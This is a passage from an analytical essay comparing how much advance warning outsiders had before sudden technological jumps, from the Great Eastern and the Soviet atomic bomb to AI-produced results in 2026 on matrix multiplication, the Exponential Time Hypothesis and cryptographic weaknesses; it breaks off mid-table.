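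The method taught in school multiplies two n-by-n grids in about n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen cut each grid into four blocks and combined them with seven block multiplications instead of eight. If the same trick is repeated inside each block, and again inside the smaller ones, doubling n multiplies the work by seven, so the number of steps grows as n^2.807, where 2.807 is the base-2 logarithm of 7. Researchers have been trying to lower this exponent ever since. It cannot go below 2 because just writing down the answer takes n² steps, as Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021) explains.

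By 1990, Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd had lowered the upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent to 2.375477. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) lists two later records, 2.371339 from 2024 and 2.371177 from 2026. OpenAI then proved a bound of 2.25 in one of 722 AI-generated manuscripts it put online on the night of 6 October 2026. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported the release the next morning in *Open No More* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity.

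As with nuclear weapons, the size of this jump depends on the trend we choose:

| Earlier trend | Progress on that trend | Years needed to go from 2.3713 to 2.25 | Size after subtracting 2 elapsed years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 to 2024, same amount each year | 0.0041 in 34 years | about 997 | about 995 years |
| 1990 to 2024, same percentage of the distance to 2 | 1.1% in 34 years | about 1,214 | about 1,210 years |
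| 1969 to 2024, same amount each year | 0.436 in 55 years | about 15 | about 13 years |

The estimate depends far more on the starting date than on the shape of the curve. At the average pace of 1969 to 1990, the exponent would have reached 2.25 in about 1996, so by that measure the 2026 result came thirty years late. The thousand-year figure still better reflects how surprised people were, since researchers had seen almost no progress for 34 years. *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026), another paper from that October, improved the old line of records by 0.000018, which is less than two months of progress at the 1990 to 2024 rate.

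The older records in that line all refined the same starting formula. OpenAI began instead with the multiplication of polynomials (expressions such as 3 + 2z + z²), and Pass's simplified version shows how the trick works. Suppose we want to multiply several polynomials by the same polynomial A. We replace them with differences between neighbours, multiply each difference by A, and add up the results with suitable shifts. The middle terms cancel, which leaves the first and last products with an empty stretch between them, and part of another product fits into that gap. In this way, c multiplications produce c + 2 useful outputs. Repeating the trick in many variables gives exponents as close as we like to

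(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) ÷ log(1 + 2/c).

With c = 10 this is about 2.367, which already beats the old record, and it approaches 2.25 as c grows. Pass's proof uses standard recursion and an interpolation technique from 1980, so a mathematician could conceivably have found it decades ago. Nobody could have predicted from the earlier records that the proof would come in 2026.

*Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) cites an OpenAI preprint dated 24 September that reached 2.258 and another dated 2 October that reached 2.25. So some people at OpenAI knew at least twelve days ahead that the record would fall, while the public found out when the files appeared.

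But the result gave nobody a faster computer program. OpenAI's argument showed that suitable algorithms exist but did not construct one, and it gives "no competitive finite matrix size", according to *What the Machine Invented* (2026). Pass supplied an explicit algorithm on 30 October, but the exponent describes only how the work grows with the size of the grids, and his method multiplies that work by an enormous constant. Even without the constant, lowering the exponent from 2.3713 to 2.25 would make multiplying two 10,000-by-10,000 grids only about three times faster. The earlier records had the same problem. Sherry and Thompson's *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021) found no implementation of the 1990 algorithm or its successors.

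### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Matrix multiplication moved in the direction researchers had hoped for. Three weeks later, OpenAI refuted something that most experts in the field believed.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. Each clause in the puzzle lists three conditions on yes-or-no variables, and a solution must meet at least one condition in every clause. With n variables there are 2ⁿ possible settings. Better methods had reduced the work to about 1.31ⁿ steps, which still grows exponentially. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that, for some constant c greater than zero, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, so exponential growth is unavoidable.

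The new algorithm takes 2^O(n log log n ÷ √log n) steps, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The O stands for an unstated constant multiplier. As n grows, log log n ÷ √log n shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any positive constant c, which makes the hypothesis false.

About two years earlier, Gasarch had written that the hypothesis was "widely believed", in a note that he later published in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). He had little basis for this beyond his own opinion and many people's failed attempts to find a faster method, which he said were not mathematical evidence. He had also just published a textbook with Erik Demaine and Mohammad Hajiaghayi on what follows from such assumptions. They probably would not have written it if they had expected the hypothesis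 to be disproved.

A few experts were less sure. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in several such assumptions, including a stronger version of this one, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. Ryan Williams, another theorist, put the chance that P = NP at 20 percent, which Computational Complexity (2018) considered nearly 20 points too high. If P = NP, 3-SAT has a fast algorithm and the hypothesis fails, so his estimate implied at least a 20 percent chance of failure. That doubt was reasonable, but it didn't indicate when or how the hypothesis might fail. A better sign came earlier in October 2026, when an Anthropic model refuted two similar assumptions about other problems. Anyone who concluded from this that the hypothesis might fail too had perhaps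 three weeks' notice.

Williams learned of the result before the public did. According to *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), OpenAI asked him to lead the effort to understand, check and release it, and he brought in Impagliazzo and Paturi. Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so the group prepared a clearer one before publication.

The refutation has no practical use yet, for much the same reason as the matrix result. With 1,000 variables, log log n ÷ √log n is about 1.05 in base-2 logarithms, so even if the hidden constant were 1, the bound would be no better than trying every setting. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) calculated the problem size at which a rival algorithm, which Anthropic released soon after OpenAI's, would overtake the best earlier methods. For puzzles with one clause per variable,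 his improved version becomes faster at about 2^420 clauses, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. He also proved that for 3-SAT in general, no algorithm built along the same lines can help below about 2^6000 variables, so ordinary tuning won't make it usable.

Theorists had to react at once because hundreds, possibly thousands, of published results assumed the hypothesis. Within weeks, *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) showed that most of these results need only a small change. The paper returns to a weaker hypothesis from 1990, which the new algorithms do not contradict.

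### How often algorithms improve in large steps

October 2026 was an extreme month, but large steps are common in the theory of algorithms. Sherry and Thompson used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to study 113 families of algorithms that textbook authors considered important. Each family contains all the methods for one problem. They counted an advance only if it reduced how fast the worst-case work grows with the size of the input. By this measure, the average family had seen only 1.44 improvements since its first algorithm. Around half the families had improved little or not at all, while 14 percent had made transformative gains, typically when an exponential method was replaced by one whose work grows far more slowly. Hardware got faster fairly smoothly over the same decades, whereas algorithms made "large, but infrequent improvements".

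Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, looked at what programs could do in practice and found a different pattern. Chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year over four decades, with roughly half the gain probably coming from better hardware. Go programs gained about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year, and programs that solve problems like 3-SAT became 5 to 15 percent faster each year in competitions. She concluded that improvements tend to be incremental and fairly smooth on a scale of years.

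These findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. A worst-case growth rate can change only when somebody proves a new result, so it moves in steps. A chess program improves through many small adjustments as well as the occasional large idea, and its rating also reflects faster machines. Grace's evidence therefore deserves more weight for anyone who needs warning of a practical ability. But it comes from only a few fields, and she warns that people tend to publish figures for problems where progress has been fast.

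Some theoretical steps are more useful in practice than the matrix records. Sherry and Thompson could count the actual steps for 65 percent of their algorithm families and found that, on the whole, hidden constants had not grown as growth rates fell. The gains also depend heavily on the size of the problem. In nearest-neighbour search, which finds the most similar item in a collection, the total improvement ranged from about 15-fold for a hundred items to about 4 million-fold for a hundred million. An idea that looks minor in a small test can therefore matter a great deal with much more data.

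### Public-key cryptography, in secret and in public

In cryptography, a new idea can change what people can do with little need to build anything, and those who have the idea often want to keep it secret.

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In 1970 James Ellis, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, argued that this was unnecessary because a receiver could give everyone a key for locking messages and keep a different key for unlocking them. Ellis did not know how to make such keys, but his colleague Clifford Cocks found a way in 1973. Cocks's method relied on the fact that a computer could easily multiply two large prime numbers, but nobody knew a fast way to recover them from the product. Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, soon found a second method.

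GCHQ kept this work secret until December 1997. Meanwhile, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, and in 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman came up with essentially Cocks's method, now called RSA after their initials.

GCHQ had about six years' private warning that people might soon be able to send coded messages without first sharing a key. It apparently did little with the warning because the methods looked impractical on the computers of the time. The public did not benefit from GCHQ's head start but still had plenty of notice of the change, because public-key cryptography did not become part of everyday life until people began shopping on the web in the mid-1990s.

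### Shor's algorithm and a machine still to be built

In 1994 Peter Shor, at Bell Labs, showed that a quantum computer could find the prime factors of large numbers quickly. His algorithm also breaks the other main public-key methods of the time, which rest on a related problem.

Factoring 15 shows the principle. Dividing successive powers of another number, say 7, by 15 leaves remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1, which then repeat, so the period is 4. Half of that is 2, and 7² is 49. The numbers on either side of 49 each share a factor with 15: 48 shares 3, and 50 shares 5. For the 617-digit numbers in common RSA keys, an ordinary computer would take far too long to find the period. A quantum computer can work on many powers at once in a way that makes the wrong periods cancel out.

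When Peter Shor published his quantum factoring algorithm in 1994, no machine could run it, and no laboratory used it to factor even 15 until 2001. No quantum computer can yet break the encryption keys used in practice, so there have been 32 years of notice so far. Further ideas can reduce the work that remains. Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated in 2019 that breaking a common RSA key would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In 2025 Gidney reduced the estimate to under a million with the same hardware assumptions.

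Governments were slow to act on the notice. The US National Security Agency (NSA) announced in 2015 that it planned to switch to post-quantum cryptography (methods that should resist quantum computers). NIST, the American standards institute, called for candidates the following year and published its first three standards in August 2024. According to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026), British and American authorities aim to complete the switch by the start of 2031, which would be 37 years after Shor's discovery.

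That is already too late for some secrets. ABC News also reports that, according to the NSA, adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. By the cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule, a secret is at risk if the years it must last plus the years the switch takes exceed the years until a quantum computer arrives. A hospital that must protect records for 25 years and needs five years to change its systems would have to begin 30 years before that arrival.

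### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased AI models had led their researchers, working separately, to mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses had always existed and the companies had found them "in recent months". The statement does not name any algorithm, and the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Outsiders therefore cannot measure the jump or tell how much warning insiders had.

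The public learned of the discoveries in stages over four days. The NSA referred to them on 2 December, when it told operators of national security systems to adopt post-quantum encryption immediately. The *Financial Times* linked the warning to the two companies the next day, and their joint statement followed on Saturday (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). A British cyber security official, whose agency the NSA had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use. He and the companies agreed that it posed no immediate threat.

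Outsiders had an earlier hint. In the summer, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reported that its Claude model could find flaws in the mathematics of cryptographic algorithms, not only in the software that uses them. One target was HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. On 29 July, Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) pointed out that nobody had deployed HAWK and that the attack roughly halved its strength in bits but would still take exponential time. Four months before the December announcement, a careful reader could have concluded that more discoveries were likely, but could not have known which algorithms to replace.

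Replacements already existed. Post-quantum standards use different mathematics from the older methods, and the companies say these standards do not share the new weaknesses. An organisation already switching because of quantum computers can therefore deal with both threats by finishing sooner. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their own deadline from several years away to the first half of 2027. If these weaknesses had been found in 2010, there would have been no post-quantum standard to switch to, and NIST took eight years to agree on one.

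This protection has limits. Two of NIST's three 2024 standards depend on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Researchers trust these problems largely because nobody has found a fast way to solve them, which was also the main argument for the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Anthropic's models have separately found a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, although the companies say it is unrelated to the December weaknesses. The third standard uses different mathematics, so defenders can fall back on it.

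### What outsiders could see

| Case | Source event | First good sign for outsiders | First demonstration | First use that mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 1899 to 1902 | by 1905, witnessed flights | December 1903 | 1911 to 1914, in war |
| Public-key cryptography | 1970 at GCHQ, 1976 in public | 1976 | 1973 at GCHQ, 1977 in public | mid-1990s |
| Shor's algorithm | 1994 | 1994 | 2001, on the number 15 | none yet |
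| Matrix multiplication at 2.25 | by 2 October 2026 | 6 October 2026 | the proof itself | none yet |
| Refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis | by 25 October 2026 | 26 October 2026 | the proof itself | none yet |
| December 2026 weaknesses | undisclosed | 2 to 5 December 2026 | undisclosed | none known |

The long waits in the last column again reflect the work that remained after the idea. Aeroplanes needed better engines, public-key cryptography needed cheap computers and a network, and Shor's algorithm needs a new kind of machine. These cases don't include an idea that needed almost no further work and was put to important use straight away. A way to break widely used cryptography on ordinary computers would be an example, and whoever had it might well keep it secret.

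People working on an idea also leave fewer traces than people working on a bomb. In 1939 an observer could have noticed governments trying to buy uranium, but GCHQ's mathematicians needed only paper. How much warning outsiders get therefore depends mainly on what the people with the idea choose to publish.

However, a secret idea may not stay exclusive for long. Diffie and Hellman reached the same idea as Ellis six years later, and Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in current cryptography within the same few months. The companies gave a similar reason for hurrying to replace that cryptography: "American labs are not the only research labs."

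## How much notice came with concentrated investment?

We might expect concentrated investment to give outsiders the longest warning, because building the largest ship in the world, for example, takes shareholders, a shipyard and several years, while a mathematician can work out an idea in private. When builders announced their plans, outsiders usually had between two and seven years' notice, often with a published design. Rivals of governments that worked in secret could often see that something large was under way, but misjudged what it could do or when it would be ready.

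### Projects built in the open

Isambard Kingdom Brunel sketched the *Great Eastern* in 1852, and a shipping company adopted the plan that year. He wanted a ship that could steam to Australia without stopping for coal, which determined its size. A ship's room for coal grows with the cube of its length, but water resistance grows only with roughly the square, so a bigger ship can carry fuel for a longer voyage. In 1854, workers began building it beside the Thames in London, where anybody on the river could watch. The company sold tickets for the launch in November 1857, but the ship stuck on the slipway and did not float until the end of January 1858. It first crossed the Atlantic in June 1860.

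A rival shipowner thus had more than five years' notice of the ship and about eight years' notice of its first ocean crossing. Ignoring it would have been his best response, since the Far Eastern trade never filled it. According to Grace, it was about forty years before anyone built a ship that was bigger by many measures. Rivals could learn the ship's size from the published plans, but they could not easily judge its importance from them.

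The first Atlantic telegraph took less time. Cyrus Field, an American businessman, took up the idea in 1854. He and his British partners founded the Atlantic Telegraph Company in late 1856, which finished laying a working cable in August 1858 after several failed attempts. Telegraph cables had crossed the English Channel since 1851, so the Atlantic cable was new mainly in its length, about 2,000 miles.

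Experts disagreed about what that length would do to the signal. The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, had calculated that the delay in a cable grows with the square of its length, because a cable twice as long has twice the electrical resistance and absorbs twice as much charge before a signal gets through. By this rule, the delay in a 2,000-mile cable would be about 6,400 times as long as in a 25-mile cable of the same design. The company's electrician, Wildman Whitehouse, rejected the rule, and he and his colleagues sent signals through some 2,000 miles of cable joined on land. Both men were partly right, since the Atlantic cable worked but took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message.

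When the cable failed after a few weeks, some people suspected it had been a hoax. Grace attributes most of the eight-year wait for a replacement to lack of support, although the evidence improved during that time. In 1861 a British committee reported that only about 3,000 of the 11,000 miles of undersea cable laid so far still worked, but it traced the failures to mistakes that manufacturers could avoid. An informed investor therefore had about five years' warning before lasting service began in 1866. The *Great Eastern* laid the new cable, after losing another in mid-ocean the year before. Operators were sending telegrams less than a day after the ship reached port, at about eight words a minute.

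The George Washington Bridge came with the clearest notice. The engineer Gustav Lindenthal proposed a span of nearly 3,000 feet across the Hudson in the 1880s. New York and New Jersey authorised a bridge in 1925, builders broke ground in 1927, and the bridge opened in October 1931, about eight months ahead of schedule. The ferry companies, which stood to lose customers, had more than six years to prepare. The new theory behind the bridge's thin deck did not shorten the warning, because the designers applied it in a public project.

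### The gun that shelled Paris

On the morning of 23 March 1918, explosions began in Paris with no aircraft in sight. Many people assumed German planes were bombing from too high to see. Artillery experts examined the fragments and realised within hours that they came from shells, although the gun was 75 miles away.

Early in the war, engineers at Krupp, the German arms manufacturer, found that a shell fired steeply enough goes much farther than expected because it spends most of its flight in thin air. In 1916 they began work on a gun to exploit this. They fitted long, narrow tubes into existing naval gun barrels, so they did not need a new industry or a scarce material whose purchase might have revealed the project. The gun could throw a shell 25 miles high, and AI Impacts counts it among the ten large, robust jumps.

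The gun's purpose also made it hard to anticipate. Germany used it mainly to frighten Parisians. Its shells were small, its barrel wore out quickly, and it was too inaccurate to aim at anything smaller than a city. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. An Allied officer extrapolating from ordinary artillery would have been looking for more useful guns. The investment took about two years and gave the people of Paris no warning.

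### The Soviet atomic bomb

A project to build an atomic bomb is much harder to conceal. Stalin ordered an all-out effort in August 1945, just after Hiroshima, and the first Soviet bomb exploded on 29 August 1949. American officials knew about the project all along, but not its timetable. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, follows the dates that the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and its predecessor expected:

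| When analysts wrote | Earliest date they thought possible | Date they thought likely |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | 1950 to 1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 | none given |
| December 1947 | 1951 | doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |

The last of these came five days before the test. As analysts studied the question, their dates became more precise and less accurate.

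The analysts' biggest mistake concerned uranium. The United States and Britain had bought up most of the world's rich ore, some of it more than half uranium, while Soviet miners often had to use ore that was only 1 or 2 percent uranium. The analysts relied on prewar geological surveys, which did not show how much the Soviet Union could mine. By 1946 it was already mining deposits in the Urals that the analysts had no direct evidence of.

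They did have indirect evidence. An engineer at a chemical plant near Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was making large amounts of exceptionally pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from its ore. In January 1947 the plant was shipping 30 tons a month. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year, and nobody had a non-nuclear use for so much calcium of that purity. Another source at the plant later supplied shipping papers for three rail cars of the calcium sent to a uranium works near Moscow.

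CIA analysts calculated that this much calcium could yield up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In less than four years, Soviet factories working at that rate would have used up all the uranium the analysts thought the country had. The analysts concluded that the programme must be going badly. They could equally have concluded that their estimate of the reserves was too low. The calcium figure was better evidence than that estimate because somebody had counted the shipments.

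By July 1948 the analysts had raised their estimate of Soviet uranium, which led them to predict more bombs but not an earlier first bomb. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum to President Truman, gave a maximum of 20 Soviet bombs in 1955 if the first came in 1953, or 50 if it came in 1950.

The analysts also counted from too late a date. In June 1947 they believed that Soviet scientists had at most a small experimental reactor, like the one Fermi's team had started in Chicago in December 1942. The Americans had needed a little over 31 months to get from that reactor to the Trinity test. Adding the same interval to June 1947 gave January 1950, which the analysts called the absolute lower limit. But the first Soviet reactor had been running since 25 December 1946. Counting from that date gives early August 1949, about three weeks before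 the actual Soviet test.

American experience would have been an excellent guide to this last stretch if the analysts had known when it began, although Steury argues that it was a poor guide to the Soviet timetable. The two timetables matched so closely partly by luck, because Soviet scientists had worse ore but also knew that a bomb could work and had stolen details of the American design. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of documents on the test, credits espionage with saving them a year or two, while CIA analysts had assumed that it would make no difference.

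The CIA's director told Congress afterwards that the estimate had been only "a few months" off. That is roughly true of the earliest date analysts gave, but the date they considered most probable was almost four years off (not the five or more that Ikani gives). Fay (2014) objects to the usual description of this as a failed prediction, because intelligence estimates are not meant to predict. This is a fair point about how to read the estimates, since analysts did give a range of dates. But the July 1948 estimate was still wrong, because analysts gave mid-1950 as the earliest date by which a Soviet bomb was even "remotely possible", and the Soviets had one before then.

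The United States learned of the test anyway, because officials had prepared for the chance that the forecasts were wrong. In September 1947 Dwight Eisenhower, then the army's chief of staff, assigned the air force to detect foreign nuclear tests. Its planes were collecting dust routinely by the spring of 1949, and on 3 September one of them picked up radioactive debris between Japan and Alaska. The system's 111 earlier alarms had all come from natural causes. On 20 September, one CIA office again put the most probable date of a Soviet bomb at mid-1953. Truman announced the Soviet test three days later.

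### Range as a threshold

Aeroplanes lacked the range to compete for the Atlantic speed record until June 1919, when the first non-stop flight across the ocean averaged 106 knots (nautical miles per hour). AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* counts this as a jump of 351 years.

Someone could have used earlier distance records to estimate roughly when an aeroplane would cross the Atlantic. The Wright brothers flew 24 miles in 1905, and a French pilot flew about 630 miles without landing in 1912, so range was doubling roughly every year and a half. At that pace, an aeroplane would have been able to fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed for the crossing in about 1914. In 1913 the *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper, offered £10,000 for a crossing, and the American manufacturer Glenn Curtiss built a flying boat for an attempt planned for August 1914, but war broke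 out first. When the contest resumed, John Alcock and Arthur Whitten Brown won it in a modified bomber, so they benefited from heavy wartime spending on aircraft.

An aeroplane can cross an ocean slowly, but a long-range ballistic missile has to be fast because it burns its fuel in the first few minutes and then coasts, so its range depends on its speed when the engine stops. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a projectile launched at 45 degrees with speed v lands at a distance R = v² ÷ g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Its ground speed is v ÷ √2, or √(gR ÷ 2), so four times the range takes twice the speed. For the shortest Atlantic crossing, Grace calculated a ground speed of about 7,000 knots.

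Anyone with a list of missile ranges could have used this to forecast the jump. American intelligence agencies had such a list in the CIA's *Soviet Guided Missile Capabilities and Probable Programs* (1955), which gives the ranges that analysts thought Soviet missiles could reach and when. The speeds below allow for the curve of the Earth:

| Range in nautical miles | When analysts thought it possible | Average speed over the ground |
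|---|---|---|
| 350 | 1954 | about 3,400 knots |
| 850 to 900 | 1955 to 1956 | about 5,100 knots |
| 1,600 | 1958 to 1959 | about 6,500 knots |
| 5,500 | 1960 to 1961 | about 10,100 knots |

In AI Impacts' data, the fastest Atlantic crossing before the missile was at 288 knots, by a 1945 airliner design. Even the shortest-range missile in the table was more than ten times as fast, but it could not cross the ocean. The 1,600-mile missile could have crossed at the narrowest point. So in December 1955 a reader of the estimate could have predicted that the record would jump to at least 6,500 knots by about 1959, and then to around 10,000.

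The Soviet R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), flew successfully on 21 August 1957. AI Impacts gives its speed as about 10,000 knots and calls it a jump of roughly 500 years of progress at the previous rate. Jet bombers were faster than the 1945 airliner by then, so the jump may be somewhat overstated, but even a 500-knot bomber flew at only a twentieth of the missile's speed.

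Someone who plotted these ranges would have done worse at predicting the date. If range had kept growing at the rate between the 350-mile and 1,600-mile missiles in the table, it would have reached 5,500 miles in 1962 or 1963. A longer trend that starts with the German V-2, which flew about 175 nautical miles in 1944, points to the late 1960s. The Soviet government had ordered the R-7 in May 1954, and its engineers went ahead without first building a 1,600-mile missile. A trend tends to give too late a date for a jump that comes from concentrated investment, because it can't show when somebody will decide to pay to skip a step.

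### What governments forecast

In March 1957, American analysts wrote in the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Programs in the Guided Missile Field* that they had "no direct evidence" of a Soviet ICBM. They inferred one from what the Soviet military would want, what Soviet industry could make and how long American projects had taken, assuming that serious work had begun in 1948. They expected the first missiles to be ready for use in 1960 or 1961.

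The Soviet government announced the success of its August flight in TASS's *Announcement of Soviet ICBM Test* (1957), which *Pravda* printed on the 27th. Members of Congress asked the CIA whether the claim was true, and the agency could neither confirm nor deny it. Three weeks later, the CIA's *Evaluation of Evidence Concerning Soviet ICBM Flight Tests* (1957) concluded that there had probably been two tests, on 21 August and 7 September.

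In December 1957, after two tests of the R-7, the CIA (1957) brought its date for the first usable Soviet missiles forward to between mid-1958 and mid-1959. This was too early, as the R-7 formally entered service in January 1960. The analysts' previous forecast, made without direct evidence, was closer. The R-7 had flown, but it took many hours to prepare for launch and needed enormous launch pads, which the Soviet Union still had to build.

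The Soviet Union gave far more public notice of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In the summer of 1955 both it and the United States announced plans to launch satellites during the International Geophysical Year, a scientific programme that would run from July 1957 to the end of 1958. Ryan and Keeley, in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, list what the CIA told the government before the launch on 4 October 1957:

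| When | Forecast |
|---|---|
| September 1954 | A small satellite is almost certainly feasible within three years |
| December 1955 | The Soviet Union could launch a simple satellite by 1958 |
| January 1956 | It could do so in late 1956 or early 1957 if it spares no expense |
| March 1957 | It is able to launch one in 1957 |

Soviet scientists also hinted at the date. One told the Soviet press in the summer of 1957 that the launch would come "in the next few months", and another told a colleague in July that it would be in September or October. But on 30 September, four days before the launch, the CIA reported a Soviet scientist's remark that the satellite was still undergoing tests, which suggested that the launch was not close.

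Ryan and Keeley wrote for the CIA's journal and were defending the agency's reputation, but the dated forecasts support their main point that President Eisenhower had good warning, even though the launch stunned the public. The CIA's own reviewers were more critical in 1958, pointing out that analysts had said the Soviet Union *could* launch a satellite in 1957, not that it would. Herbert Scoville, who had led the CIA's scientific intelligence, later described the episode as a case "where we guessed right, but still did not succeed".

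The analysts' success with Sputnik and the R-7 is therefore weak evidence for their methods. They had used much the same approach for the atomic bomb, drawing on American experience to fill gaps in what they knew about Soviet work, and their forecast was off by nearly four years.

Eisenhower's advisers had also warned him how people would react. In May 1955 Nelson Rockefeller, one of his assistants, called launching a satellite "a race that we cannot afford to lose". But Eisenhower cared more about keeping the satellite programme scientific and separate from military missiles. His administration chose the navy's Vanguard rocket, which would not be ready before 1958, over an army proposal that could have flown about a year earlier. He had recognised the warning that the satellite was coming but did not believe the warning about its political effect.

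### Size, purpose and progress

Outsiders can often measure a large project before they understand it. By late 1955, American analysts had reports of about 40 air-defence missile sites around Moscow. They had located a dozen accurately and found them eight or nine nautical miles apart, on two rings 25 and 45 nautical miles from the centre. Two full rings with that spacing would hold about 50 to 55 sites. The analysts estimated 55 to 60, and the finished system had 56. They could describe the roads at each site but did not know how well the missiles worked.

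A large project's purpose is easier to hide than its size. The Manhattan Project employed tens of thousands of people who did not know they were helping to make a bomb. In April 1957 CIA analysts saw signs that the Soviet Union was preparing a launch, but they could not tell whether it would be a missile test or a satellite launch. Even a clear view of the rocket would not have told them, because the R-7 was used for both.

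The Soviet bomb project was different because both its purpose and its size had leaked. Letters from German scientists to their families, and reports from others who came back from job interviews in the Soviet Union, helped show who was working on uranium and where. None of this revealed how far the work had progressed. A project's progress can stay secret even when everyone knows its purpose, and a government that needs to prepare may care most about when the project will be finished.

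| Project | Commitment to build | First success | Time between them | What outsiders expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Great Eastern* | 1852 | January 1858, afloat | over 5 years | a giant ship for the Far East |
| First Atlantic cable | late 1856 | August 1858 | under 2 years | experts disagreed |
| George Washington Bridge | 1925 | October 1931 | over 6 years | the bridge as designed, eight months later |
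| Paris Gun | 1916 | March 1918 | about 2 years | nothing |
| Soviet atomic bomb | August 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years | mid-1953 |
| R-7 missile | May 1954 | August 1957 | over 3 years | ready for use in 1960 or 1961 |

Concentrated investment did not give the longest warning. None of these projects took much more than six years from commitment to first success, which is about as long as it took to get from the discovery of fission to the bomb, and far less than the 32 years since Shor published his algorithm. The open projects did give a minimum amount of warning, since nobody could have put the bridge to use within weeks, as doctors did with X-rays. The Paris Gun shows that secrecy can remove even this minimum when the builder adapts existing equipment.

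Counting from the first public proposal would make the warning longer but less useful. Lindenthal spent decades promoting his bridge across the Hudson, and nobody ever built it. A ferry company that began preparing in the 1880s would have been about forty years early. Laws, contracts and construction were better evidence that a crossing was coming, but they gave the company only four to six years of warning.

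## Set side by side, does the source explain the differences in warning?

The source of a jump is a poor predictor of how much warning came before it. Across thirteen historical cases, informed outsiders had a median of about four and a half years' notice of jumps from discoveries, and the same for jumps from concentrated investment. Each group also includes a jump that came with almost no warning. Jumps from new ideas came with more, though this may only reflect which ideas are in the sample. How much people still had to build predicts the amount of warning better than the source does.

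The table gives the available warning before the first use that mattered. The "Intervals" column gives the years from the source event to the commitment to build, from that commitment to the first demonstration, and from the demonstration to the first use that mattered. A dash means there was no separate commitment, so the next figure runs from the source event.

| Case | Source | Intervals | Available warning | Secrecy | Remaining work | Recognised before use? |
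|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | phenomenon | –, 0.1, 0.1 | weeks | none | almost none | no |
| Superconducting cable | phenomenon | 1, 0, 21 | about 20 years | none | flexible wire from a brittle ceramic | yes |
| Fission bomb | phenomenon, then investment | 3, 4, 0.1 | 4 to 6 years | high from 1940 | a new industry | by some governments |
| Penicillin | phenomenon | 11, 1, 3 | almost 4 years | low | mass production | by few |
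| Aeroplane | idea | –, 1 to 4, 8 to 11 | 6 to 9 years | partial | engines, range, factories | mostly from 1908 |
| Public-key cryptography | idea | –, 1, 18 | about 19 years | none after 1976 | cheap computers and a network | by specialists |
| Shor's algorithm | idea | –, 7, none yet | 32 years so far | none | a new kind of computer | slowly, from 2015 |
| *Great Eastern* | investment | 0, 5½, 2½ | 8 years | none | one huge ship | plans were public |
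| Atlantic telegraph | investment | 0, 2, 8 | about 5 years | none | a better cable | by some investors |
| George Washington Bridge | investment | 0, 6½, 0 | 4 to 6 years | none | one huge bridge | plans were public |
| Paris Gun | investment | 0, 2, 0 | none | high | new tubes for old guns | no |
| Soviet atomic bomb | investment | 0, 4, 0.1 | 4 years | high, but purpose known | a new industry | yes, but not the date |
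| R-7 missile | investment | 0, 3, 2½ | about 4 years | high | a rocket and launch pads | yes |

The mathematical results of October 2026 are missing because nobody has used them, and the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 are missing because the companies have not disclosed the dates.

### Differences within and between sources

Warning times differ no more between the three groups than within them. Discoveries came with anywhere from weeks to about 20 years of warning, and investments with anywhere from none to eight years. A planner who knew only that a jump would start with a discovery rather than a construction project would have had little reason to expect more or less warning.

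The three ideas have a median warning of 19 years. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because three cases drawn at random from all thirteen would rank as high by warning only about once in forty draws. The choice of cases is a better explanation, because all three ideas needed other technologies that did not yet exist.

### Remaining work

The cases separate more clearly if we group them by how much people still had to do:

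| Remaining work | Cases | Available warning |
|---|---|---|
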